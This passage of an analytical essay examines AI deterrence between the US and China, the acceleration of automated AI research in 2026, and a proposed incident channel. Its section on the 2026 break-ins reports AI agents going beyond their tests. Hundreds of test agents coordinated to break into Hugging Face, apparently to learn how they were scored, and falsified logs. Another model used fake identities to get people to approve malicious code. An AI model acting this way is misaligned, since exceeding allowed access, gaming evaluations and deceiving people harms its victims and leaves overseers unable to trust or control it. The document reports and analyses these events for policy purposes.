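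Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because sabotage is meant to stop a project rather than to punish an earlier attack. That answers the comparison with mutual assured destruction, but it doesn't explain what would stop the victim from retaliating. Elsewhere in the essay, they argue that an imprecise red line can deter, citing American threats to answer devastating cyberattacks with nuclear weapons and the fact that no rival has taken down the American power grid. But if those threats deter attacks on the grid, they may also deter sabotage of data centres and the power plants that supply them.

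A physical attack would be even more dangerous. According to Delaney, China seems to have no long-range missile that it could fire at the American mainland without the United States wondering whether the warhead was nuclear. The attack on Iran's nuclear sites, which Hendrycks and Khoja cite as a parallel, is a poor guide because Iran had no nuclear weapons.

The dispute is also about norms. Most governments regard training an AI model as legitimate business and bombing a data centre as an act of war. Rehman and colleagues called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect norms to change as governments recognise the stakes, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Norms could well change, but if a state attacks before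 its rival accepts the new norm, the rival will still regard the attack as aggression.

China might be able to make a believable threat without being willing to fight a nuclear war. As Schelling argued, a state can do this by raising the risk of war a little, and a limited cyberattack would raise it. Delaney thinks gradual steps like this could convince Washington that Beijing was serious, which may be necessary because China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing.

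As in Cuba, though, giving way has to make the threatened side safer. If China demanded that the United States stop but continued its own project, the United States would lose its lead and still face the danger of a Chinese superintelligence. If China offered to stop too, giving way would reduce the risks of both war and catastrophe. Delaney thinks that a China worried enough to attack American projects would probably accept limits on its own. The threat is therefore much more likely to succeed as part of a proposal for mutual restraint, although each side would still have to verify that the other was complying.

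The RAND critics also feared that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this could happen, but blame it on the race to superintelligence. They argue that clear communication and inspections would reduce the risk, and they are probably right. But their advice to prepare more effective cyberattacks and leave data centres exposed could make a government feel less safe, particularly if states followed it before inspections began.

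### An estimate of the odds

Delaney divides the prediction into three steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Probability | Probability of reaching this point |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to be disempowered | 70% | 70% |
| China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% | 42% |
| The United States backs down to avoid a world war | 60% | 25% |

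He describes the final figure, 25%, as the chance that these pressures will delay AI by at least six months. By his own definitions, however, a delay of that length already happens at the second step, with a probability of 42%. The 25% is the chance that this delay happens and the United States then backs down. That leaves a 17% chance that China attacks American AI seriously enough to delay it by at least six months and the United States doesn't back down.

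Delaney's figures are personal judgements, with no record of similar events to check them against. He mentions the outcome that supporters of MAIM want most, in which the United States holds back because it expects sabotage and China never has to attack, but he does not give it a separate probability. His 25% may therefore be too low as an estimate of the chance that the threat would restrain the United States. But even a modest chance of war between nuclear powers would make the standoff dangerous to rely on.

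### What players do in simulated races

No country has openly attacked a nuclear power to stop it from building superintelligence, so simulations are the closest substitute for evidence about how leaders might react. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game, players represent governments and technology companies competing to build AI powerful enough to transform the world. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games, totalling almost 200 hours of play, held between September 2020 and July 2024. An independent specialist questioned the three senior facilitators about what they had seen.

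In these games, races often divided the players into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing side used military action to keep the winner from deploying its AI. This supports the prediction that a state facing defeat will act to prevent it. It is much weaker support for the idea that the threat of attack prevents a race, because the race went ahead and the attack followed.

Theft of AI models or the research behind them was one of the most common events in all the games. Teams often reached the most powerful AI at the same time, so several won together, which fits Wildeford and Delaney's doubts about a single dominant winner. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI development and made the situation less stable but did not stop development, which suggests that Hendrycks and Khoja may expect too much from fragile supply chains.

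In the games, good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate. Players found this difficult, and they often deceived each other even after agreeing to slow down and focus on safety. The facilitators came to believe that an agreement guaranteeing the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments was critical. Such a guarantee would address China's fear of disempowerment, which a threat of sabotage would leave in place. Running the games also made the facilitators more worried that concern over AI could lead to direct military conflict.

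MIRI's essay reports a similar pattern from tabletop exercises, including one based on the forecast *AI 2027*. Players representing the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's projects, and both countries kept developing AI, but more slowly. Even physical attacks had not stopped AI development in any exercise the author had seen, though the essay calls this a limited sample.

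RAND uses simulations to help people prepare for such decisions. Its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series in which participants work through a crisis for American national or economic security, with a facilitator playing the national security adviser.

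Games like these can reveal reactions that a formal model leaves out, but they can't show how often real governments would react the same way. Players risk nothing and know the session will end in a few hours. The designers of Intelligence Rising built it partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks and set it in race-like conditions, which makes conflict more likely. Its findings also depend on what three facilitators noticed and remembered. Still, the games and Root's model both suggest that mutual sabotage could become a normal part of the race without ending it.

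### Exposed or resilient projects

MAIM would also become more dangerous if AI projects became better protected. *Against Racing to AGI* supports deterrence in general, but warns that states might one day be unable to use covert sabotage or cyberattacks. That would leave only missiles, without the milder options that were supposed to keep a crisis under control. Governments and companies already have ordinary reasons to improve security, since the weaknesses that allow sabotage also allow theft.

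Two of the RAND critics have since proposed alternatives that do not rely on leaving AI projects exposed to sabotage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI industry more resilient so that attacking it would achieve less, an approach inspired by the developments that stabilised the Cold War. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurance instead of threatening preventive war.

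Resilience would make both sides less anxious to attack first, much as missile submarines did. But it would also remove MAIM's penalty for racing. A country whose data centres could survive any attack could continue past the catastrophe threshold, and its rival could not stop it without a wider war. Mazarr adds mutual restraint to deal with that danger, but this would again require each government to know what the other was building.

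## Automated AI research as a red line

Anyone who threatens sabotage must give rivals some idea of what would provoke it. The most discussed trigger is AI doing AI research by itself. Hendrycks and Khoja call this an intelligence recursion, meaning "fully autonomous AI research and development", and distinguish it from research in which AI only helps people. MIRI quotes Hendrycks's example of thousands of AIs doing research without human involvement. He thinks such a project would probably take months, and that rivals could detect and disrupt it.

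American developers moved much closer to this red line in 2026, though even the people who saw their internal data disagreed about how close they were.

### How a small lead could grow

Better AI speeds up AI research, which then produces better AI. Suppose AI of a certain quality doubles the speed of research, and American developers reach this level seven months before Chinese ones. By the time China gets there, the Americans will have made progress that would previously have taken 14 months. If research becomes ten times as fast, they will have made 70 months of progress, or almost six years. A seven-month lead might therefore become decisive. The gap would be smaller if Chinese laboratories could copy American models or methods.

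The loop might also slow down, because each advance tends to be harder to find than the last. Suppose a new generation of AI takes 12 months to build. If each generation makes research twice as fast, but the next one needs 1.5 times as much work, the time between generations falls to nine months and then to just under seven. If each generation makes research only 1.5 times as fast and the next needs twice as much work, the time rises to 16 months and then to 21. The acceleration sustains itself only in the first case. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a formal model of this question in a July 2026 note for METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems.

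Full automation would also make it easier to lose control of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that AIs would design their successors with broad freedom and very little human oversight. Automated research is therefore one of the few candidate red lines that relate so directly to both conflict and catastrophe. It could trigger a conflict, because a rival would fear domination, and it could also be a step close to the catastrophe threshold.

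### The public record of 2026

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

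Eleven days later Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development its model Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works without humans. At level 3 Claude "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

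To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal documents and messages. Claude then studied how staff did them, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic therefore relied on its own product to assess that product's role. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only about 35% faster.

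Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI doubling the pace at which capabilities improve. In August the company reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). Its estimate of the speed-up then rose quickly, to at least 1.5 times when it released the model Opus 5.5 in September and later to 1.7 times.

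The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 people and saw test scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

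METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index. Scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

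METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and a company speeds up less than its individual employees do.

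AI research does not yet run without people. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they use AI mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, noted METR's conclusion that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. METR found no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and had little confidence in this conclusion.

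### Crossed, near or far

Whether developers have crossed the red line depends on exactly where it lies, as the table shows.

| Possible red line | Evidence from Anthropic in 2026 | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes most of the code | Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September | Yes |
| AI doubles the pace of progress | METR estimates about 2, possibly 1.3 to 3 | Perhaps |
| AI leads most of the research | 26% in August | No |
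| AI does research with no human involved | None in any area measured | No |
| Acceleration sustains itself | Nobody has shown that it does | Unknown |

The figure for code comes from a company filing that Rai describes in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. In the filing, Anthropic wrote that each version of Claude helps build the next, "continuously accelerating our pace of development". A Chinese analyst could reasonably read that as an announcement that the loop had begun. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it had a reason to impress investors.

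The 26% figure is just as ambiguous. The share was below 1% six months earlier, which could mean the red line is near. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away. But the line could also be far away, because people still led about three quarters of the work, and choosing what to study may be much harder to automate than running experiments. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold that its policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

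On 9 November, Anthropic published test results for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold for doubling the pace of progress. The next day, it told the American financial regulator that the company had met the threshold, judging by what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's overall direction. A government that wanted a reason to act or to wait could find one in either document.

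It also took months to learn where Anthropic had stood in the summer. In May METR (2026) had criticised an earlier risk report from the company for relying on a small and poorly designed staff survey, and for ignoring the possibility that research could speed up a great deal before AI fully automated it. On 8 July Thomas Kwa of METR argued that coding agents had probably more than doubled individual researchers' output, citing an eightfold rise in the amount of code staff merged per day. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed its early-warning threshold, though METR still agreed that those models posed little risk of catastrophe. The review came almost four months after that date, even though METR had seen far more than any foreign government is likely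 to see.

### Whether a rival could tell

Outsiders can test a company's released models, but those tests are not enough to judge how fast its research is going. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that only direct evidence from inside a laboratory can show how much AI speeds up AI development. Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, notes that the acceleration appears only when people count unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October.

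METR could not share most of the evidence behind its conclusions because Anthropic removed it from the report. McCandlish defended the removal partly by arguing that publishing what was driving the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster. This makes verification difficult, because the evidence China would need to judge how close the United States was to automated research might also help China achieve it.

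*When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, warns that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out. It found that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Chinese readers learned of Anthropic's 26% figure within a day, but only because Anthropic had published it. Americans have the same problem with China. In March the Chinese developer MiniMax advertised a model as "self-evolving" and claimed the model had done a large share of its own training research. Tom's Hardware notes that nobody outside the company had replicated the results.

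In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues more broadly against relying on observation. Governments tend to watch computing power, chips and data centres, but better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data can matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which needed much less money and infrastructure than leading American models, and senior officials in Washington said they were surprised. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for spies to follow.

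Arnold adds that there are many laboratories to watch, often with several sites. He expects China to find watching them easier, because American security is lax and Chinese developers are harder to infiltrate, although many Chinese companies publish their models. Spying can itself cause a crisis, since the victim cannot easily tell whether a spy wants to check its progress or steal its research. A state that fears sabotage also has a reason to spread false information to make its AI look weaker.

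Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistakes this for a bid for superintelligence, and attacks. In another, American spies miss a new model design and China wins the race.

MIRI's objections concern the red line itself. A red line needs to meet three conditions:

- A state cannot do the forbidden thing without crossing it.
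- The other side can monitor it.
- The two sides can explain it to each other clearly.

MIRI argues that automated research fails these tests. AI speeds up research gradually, so a developer can advance in steps that never quite justify an attack, another case of salami tactics. The developer may also move toward automated research without aiming to, because a model trained to write better software is probably better at AI research too. Developers often can't predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can make it more capable after training by giving it better tools. By the time a state had deployed fully automated researchers, a rival would have very little time to respond.

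Hendrycks's red line depends on whether people supervise the AIs, so the number of AIs would not show whether it had been crossed. According to Mint, about 30,000 of Anthropic's AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August. That is more than the thousands in Hendrycks's example, but it does not cross his red line because people still supervise the agents. Satellite images of a data centre would not show whether that supervision had stopped, and a company could keep a few supervisors just to claim that its research was not fully automated.

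Hendrycks and Khoja give Arnold the same answer they give the RAND critics, that this danger comes from the race itself. But under MAIM, states would have to decide whether to carry out sabotage based on information that may be badly wrong, so the objection still matters for whether MAIM would work.

They answer MIRI that automated research is a specific activity worth deterring, unlike a vague threshold such as "AGI", and that most projections allow months or years between full automation and superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence does not require a precise red line. Laws often use terms such as "reasonable" and still influence how people behave. Governments could begin with an imprecise line and clarify it through regular talks.

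The comparison with law is weak because courts decide what counts as reasonable, and no court could do so for Washington and Beijing. The example of the American power grid has a different problem. Vague red lines work best when keeping a safe distance from them requires little sacrifice. A rival that is unsure how bad a cyberattack on the grid must be to provoke nuclear retaliation can leave the grid alone and lose little, but an AI developer that stayed well clear of automated research would give up the tools that make it competitive.

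Hendrycks and Khoja think better transparency would solve much of this, and expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI considers this argument circular, since a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out its threat. The argument is not completely circular, because a government might agree to inspections for other reasons or give in to a threat based on incomplete evidence. But a state acting on incomplete evidence is more likely to sabotage a rival that has complied.

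### Other possible red lines

Governments could draw red lines elsewhere. The table compares five candidates.

| Red line | Can governments define it? | Could a rival see it? | How is it tied to the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Roughly, but it arrives by degrees | Mostly from inside the laboratory | Closely, to both domination and loss of control |
| Training compute above a fixed amount | Yes, as a number | Partly, from data centres and power use | Loosely, because methods become more efficient |
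| A lead above a fixed size | Only with an agreed measure | Partly, since companies hold back their best models | Closely to domination, loosely to loss of control |
| Denial of chips | Yes, though minor restrictions blur it | Yes, if a government announces it | Mainly through the rival's reaction |
| Seizure of Taiwan's chip plants | Yes | Yes | Closely to war, loosely to an AI catastrophe |

A cap on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is the easiest technical limit to write down, but it could have missed Anthropic's acceleration in 2026. METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Eric Drexler makes a similar point in AI Prospects' *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, writing that more efficient algorithms undermine predictions based on hardware.

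The size of the lead depends on the measure. Stanford HAI (2026) reports March ratings, based on people's votes between pairs of models, of 1,503 for Anthropic's best model and 1,449 for Alibaba's. By the standard formula for chess ratings, people would prefer the American model about 58% of the time, which makes the race sound much closer than a seven-month lag does. Drexler also warns that clear knowledge of the gap could be dangerous, because a state that became certain it was losing might turn to extreme measures.

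The last two candidates concern access to chips. If the United States denied China chips, China would have to decide how much of this to tolerate. Losing access could convince Beijing that it was about to lose the race, though it would not bring AI closer to escaping control. Taiwan matters because its plants make most of the world's advanced chips. Washington is deliberately vague about how it would respond to a Chinese attack on the island. Still, everyone would recognise a full-scale invasion, whereas automated research has no such visible starting point.

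### Setting the line early or late

MIRI recommends drawing red lines much earlier, for example at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Governments can monitor factories and data centres far more easily than research. But the same chips run hospital software and translation services, so an early limit would delay many useful applications to prevent a danger that might be years away. IFP, an American think tank, warns that slowing AI could mean less economic growth and fewer new cures. It therefore suggests deciding in advance which kinds of automated research would be dangerous enough to justify a slowdown, and moving resources to other work only if developers go beyond those limits.

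This would require less sacrifice, but someone would have to notice the speed-up in time. Suppose Washington and Beijing agree that AI must not more than double the pace of progress, and that every measurement has the same proportional error as METR's main estimate. Inspectors could be fairly sure that a developer was below the limit only if they measured a speed-up of less than about 1.4, and fairly sure that it was above the limit only if they measured more than about 2.5. A very cautious developer would stop at 1.4 and might give up a lot of harmless progress. A rival that wanted proof before acting would wait until 2.5, when it might be too late. By its own estimates, Anthropic had passed 1.4 by September. A foreign government would have poorer data, so its estimates would be even less certain.

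This resembles the chip game, in which people behaved well when they knew the threshold exactly and badly when they knew only a range. A response that grew stronger as research sped up would not require a single threshold. A later section covers a Chinese proposal for graded responses.

Delay makes a late red line even riskier. METR reported that Anthropic might have crossed its early-warning threshold by 15 July, but the report came 16 weeks after that date. If Anthropic had crossed it, 16 weeks at twice the old pace would have brought as much progress as more than seven months did before, which is about the whole American lead over China. A red line at full automation would leave even less room for delay if research had already become much faster by then.

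Amodei has proposed limiting the loop's speed rather than setting a point at which it must stop. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days for the industry. Anthropic finished three unreleased models in about three months, so under the longer wait each model would probably be ready before its predecessor could help with research.

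A waiting period is easier to define than automated research, because it depends on when a model is ready and when researchers first use it. It also requires giving up much less than a ban on large data centres would. But a foreign government could not observe either date from outside. It would need inspectors in the laboratory, or records of computer use that the developer could not fake.

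## The AI agent break-ins of 2026 and the US–China incident channel

In 2026 AI agents broke into computer systems that no person had told them to attack. None of these break-ins caused an international crisis, but a similar one could start a conflict that neither Washington nor Beijing wanted. There was a similar risk in 1962, when a Soviet officer in Cuba could shoot down an American plane without asking Moscow. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, though they left almost everything about it undecided.

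### How people learned of the break-ins

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR published its *Brief independent investigation* on 26 August. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been in contact with each other, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI therefore took a week after the attack ended to identify the probable source, and outsiders took more than six weeks to publish an explanation.

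Other cases took longer to come out. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health portal in June, but the government did not receive a report of it until September. OpenAI agents also probed US government websites over the summer, which OpenAI disclosed in late September, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026). Veja counts these as break-ins too, although probing a site is not the same as getting in. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July and that they dated back to April.

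People could still stop these agents once they knew what was happening, so this was not a full loss of control. But for days or months the people responsible for the agents did not know about this activity, and a government that asked them for an explanation would have got a wrong answer or none.

### A hypothetical break-in during a crisis

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start a war. The following scenario is invented.

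Chinese and American warships are facing each other near Taiwan. An American company is testing a group of AI agents when they leave the test environment and enter the network of a state-owned electricity company in Fujian, the Chinese province opposite Taiwan. They copy files and alter some records but don't interrupt the power supply. Nobody in the US government knows about the test.

**After an hour**, the electricity company knows that someone is in its network and which machines are affected. The connection leads to rented servers that anyone could be using. Engineers can't yet tell whether the intruder has left behind anything that could cause a blackout. Chinese commanders can easily see a motive, because a blackout in Fujian would help the American navy. They have to decide whether to disconnect part of the grid and whether to put their forces on alert. They have no equivalent of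 the ground radar that Petrov could check against his satellite warning in 1983.

**After a day**, investigators may have noticed that the intruder works too fast and in too many places at once to be a team of people. That points to AI, but military hackers use AI too. The altered records make the intrusion look deliberate, though the agents at Hugging Face also falsified logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. If the agents had contacted employees under false names, Chinese investigators would probably suspect a spy agency. In a similar case that came to light in August, an Anthropic model used fake identities to persuade real people to approve malicious code, according to ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Beijing asks Washington for an explanation, and Washington says truthfully that it ordered no attack. It can't say who was responsible, because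 the company has not yet connected its test with the events in Fujian.

After a month, the company would probably have found the cause, and Washington could show Beijing which model was involved and what it copied. Beijing might still suspect that American intelligence had used the test as cover. By then the naval crisis would probably be over, perhaps because fighting had started. The Hugging Face investigation took longer than a month, even though the developer cooperated and no foreign government was involved.

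To see what a message from Washington could achieve on the first day, suppose Washington has a 60% chance of providing convincing technical records within a day if the break-in was an accident, and a 10% chance of faking such records if it was an attack. The table shows how likely Beijing should then think it is that the break-in was an attack, depending on what it believed before hearing from Washington.

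| Washington's response | In calm times (10% at first) | In a crisis (50% at first) |
|---|---|---|
| A denial that an attacker would also give | 10% | 50% |
| Convincing records | 2% | 14% |
| No records within a day | 20% | 69% |

A denial without evidence changes nothing, even if it arrives quickly. Records help a great deal, but an innocent government that can't find them in time looks guiltier than before. A hotline would therefore help little on the first day unless the company had already told its own government what went wrong. Washington would also have to be willing to share information about an American company's systems with a rival during a confrontation.

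If a Chinese agent entered an American state network instead, Washington might be even harder to convince. Bessent already says that "dangerous" Chinese models are being used in cyberattacks (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Many Chinese companies also publish their models, so the agent's operator could be a criminal in a third country, in which case Beijing would have no records to hand over.

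Researchers on both sides recognise the danger. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that AI-enabled cyber incidents "could easily be misinterpreted as intentional escalation". *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes a similar concern from the researcher Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He called a hotline a step in the right direction but said it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no attack was under way.

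### What Trump and Xi agreed in September

Officials from the two governments had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and later that year Joe Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue under the next American president, which Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes mainly to how the American side was staffed. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start talks again, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

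Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the first new session took place in September as part of the two countries' trade negotiations. Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits", with another exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China's State Council published almost the same two commitments the next day. Neither government promised to slow AI down or to report any particular event.

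The main difference is the name. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use his term, but the Chinese text still refers to AI. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, including the kind of agents that broke into Hugging Face. If the term were read in its ordinary sense, there would be no "super intelligence incidents" to report, because superintelligence doesn't exist yet.

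Neither text defined "incident", an omission Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Berkowitz (2026) added in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what the two sides would tell each other. In comments for the news agency AFP, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would staff each end of the line.

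Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, gave a longer list of unsettled questions. In Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, it cites someone involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said the two sides had too little time in September and planned to work on specifics in November. They still had to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what would happen to a government that failed to report one. Yuyuan Tantian also argued that governments need a record of incidents to learn how the risks are changing.

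American specialists have suggested different definitions. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a government would probably have to notify the other when an agent gained unauthorised access to websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

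These definitions would cover very different events. The Fujian break-in meets Triolo's test but not Chan's, because the power stayed on. Yet commanders could mistake this kind of intrusion, which does no visible damage, for preparation for an attack. The probing of American government sites might meet neither test. Triolo's definition seems better for preventing a war, but it would produce many more reports, and a rival would learn something from each one about a company's systems and a government's weaknesses.

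Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks the two leaders should hear from each other quickly if an incident affects nuclear command systems. Her division is useful for planning, but in Fujian the victim would not know at first which category applied. The channel would have to let a government ask about an intrusion it could not yet explain. An attacker could also use the channel to pass off sabotage as an accident.

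Triolo thinks both governments would first need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents domestically, and would then need technical staff to run the channel. He is right to put domestic reporting first, because if OpenAI took until September to tell Australia about a June break-in, a hotline between Canberra and Washington would have made no difference during the summer.

### What happened in November

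In September, Bessent said that officials would meet again in Shenzhen in November and that he wanted agreement on major risks such as runaway agents, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). On 10 November he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to keep human judgment in command, but he warned against illusions about their differences, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026).

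Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent described their understanding about military AI on CNBC. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a person. The second, narrower version would let AI act without a person in many cases, including most defensive action in cyberspace.

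No written statement after the talks mentioned the leaders' understanding. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported that the White House had still not published an account of the meeting a day later. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted on 28 November that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work. The Lima statement covered only nuclear weapons, but both presidents had put their names to it. Liao agreed with the aim but warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations and decide little themselves.

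A rule about military operations would not have prevented the break-ins of 2026 either, because no armed force launched them. The incident channel was more relevant, and the two governments were supposed to work out its details in the AI dialogue they had promised for November.

It is unclear whether that dialogue took place. On 21 November, udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed a session for 27 November, to be prepared within the trade talks led by Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the session as due later that month. Bessent's account of the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen does not settle the matter, since it covers the military understanding but not who would report an incident or how.

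### Levels of risk instead of one threshold

Liu Chong works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. He argues that no single threshold can permanently separate safe from unsafe AI, and that the US and China should therefore agree on levels of risk and a response to each. Similarly, the first item on Yuyuan Tantian's list for November was a common standard for classifying and grading AI risks.

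The table shows what such a scale might look like. The levels and responses are invented and are not Liu's.

| Level | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent leaves its test but enters no outside system | The developer stops the test and keeps the records |
| 2 | An agent enters a private company's system | The developer informs its government and the victim |
| 3 | An agent enters a foreign state network | The two governments exchange records within hours, and the developer suspends the model |
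| 4 | An agent keeps spreading after people try to stop it | Both governments help to contain it and suspend similar models |

Under this scale, Washington would have a duty to act in the Fujian case before anyone knew whether the agents had caused damage. Beijing would know what an honest government should do, so Washington's response would give it some evidence of whether Washington was being honest.

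Graded responses also make less depend on a single judgement, which is one weakness of a red line. In the chip game, a fine of just over €0.80 for each chip short of 20 would work as well as the single fine of just over €8 described earlier. A student who bought 19 would then pay about €0.80 instead of €8, so an error in counting would matter much less. A student who couldn't afford 20 would still have a reason to buy a few more.

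AI capabilities are much harder to count than chips. METR's estimate left it unclear whether Anthropic's pace had doubled, so a government whose only red line was a doubling would have had to either do nothing or carry out its threat. With several levels, it could demand an explanation first and keep stronger measures for stronger evidence. I think this is Liu's best argument, and it doesn't require anyone to know where the catastrophe threshold is.

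Using levels gives governments more thresholds to argue about, although less depends on each one. If the early responses are too mild, developers may accept them and keep racing. A scale based on accidents could miss the greatest danger, because a dangerous model might cause no incidents until it was too late. Levels based on capability would avoid this, but a rival would need to see inside the laboratory to apply them.

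Most importantly, the responses in this example are measures a country imposes on its own developers. If the responses were instead sabotage or sanctions by the other side, the scale would be a more detailed version of MAIM. It might make escalation more predictable, but governments would have a strong incentive to hide their accidents.

### How far the talks can go

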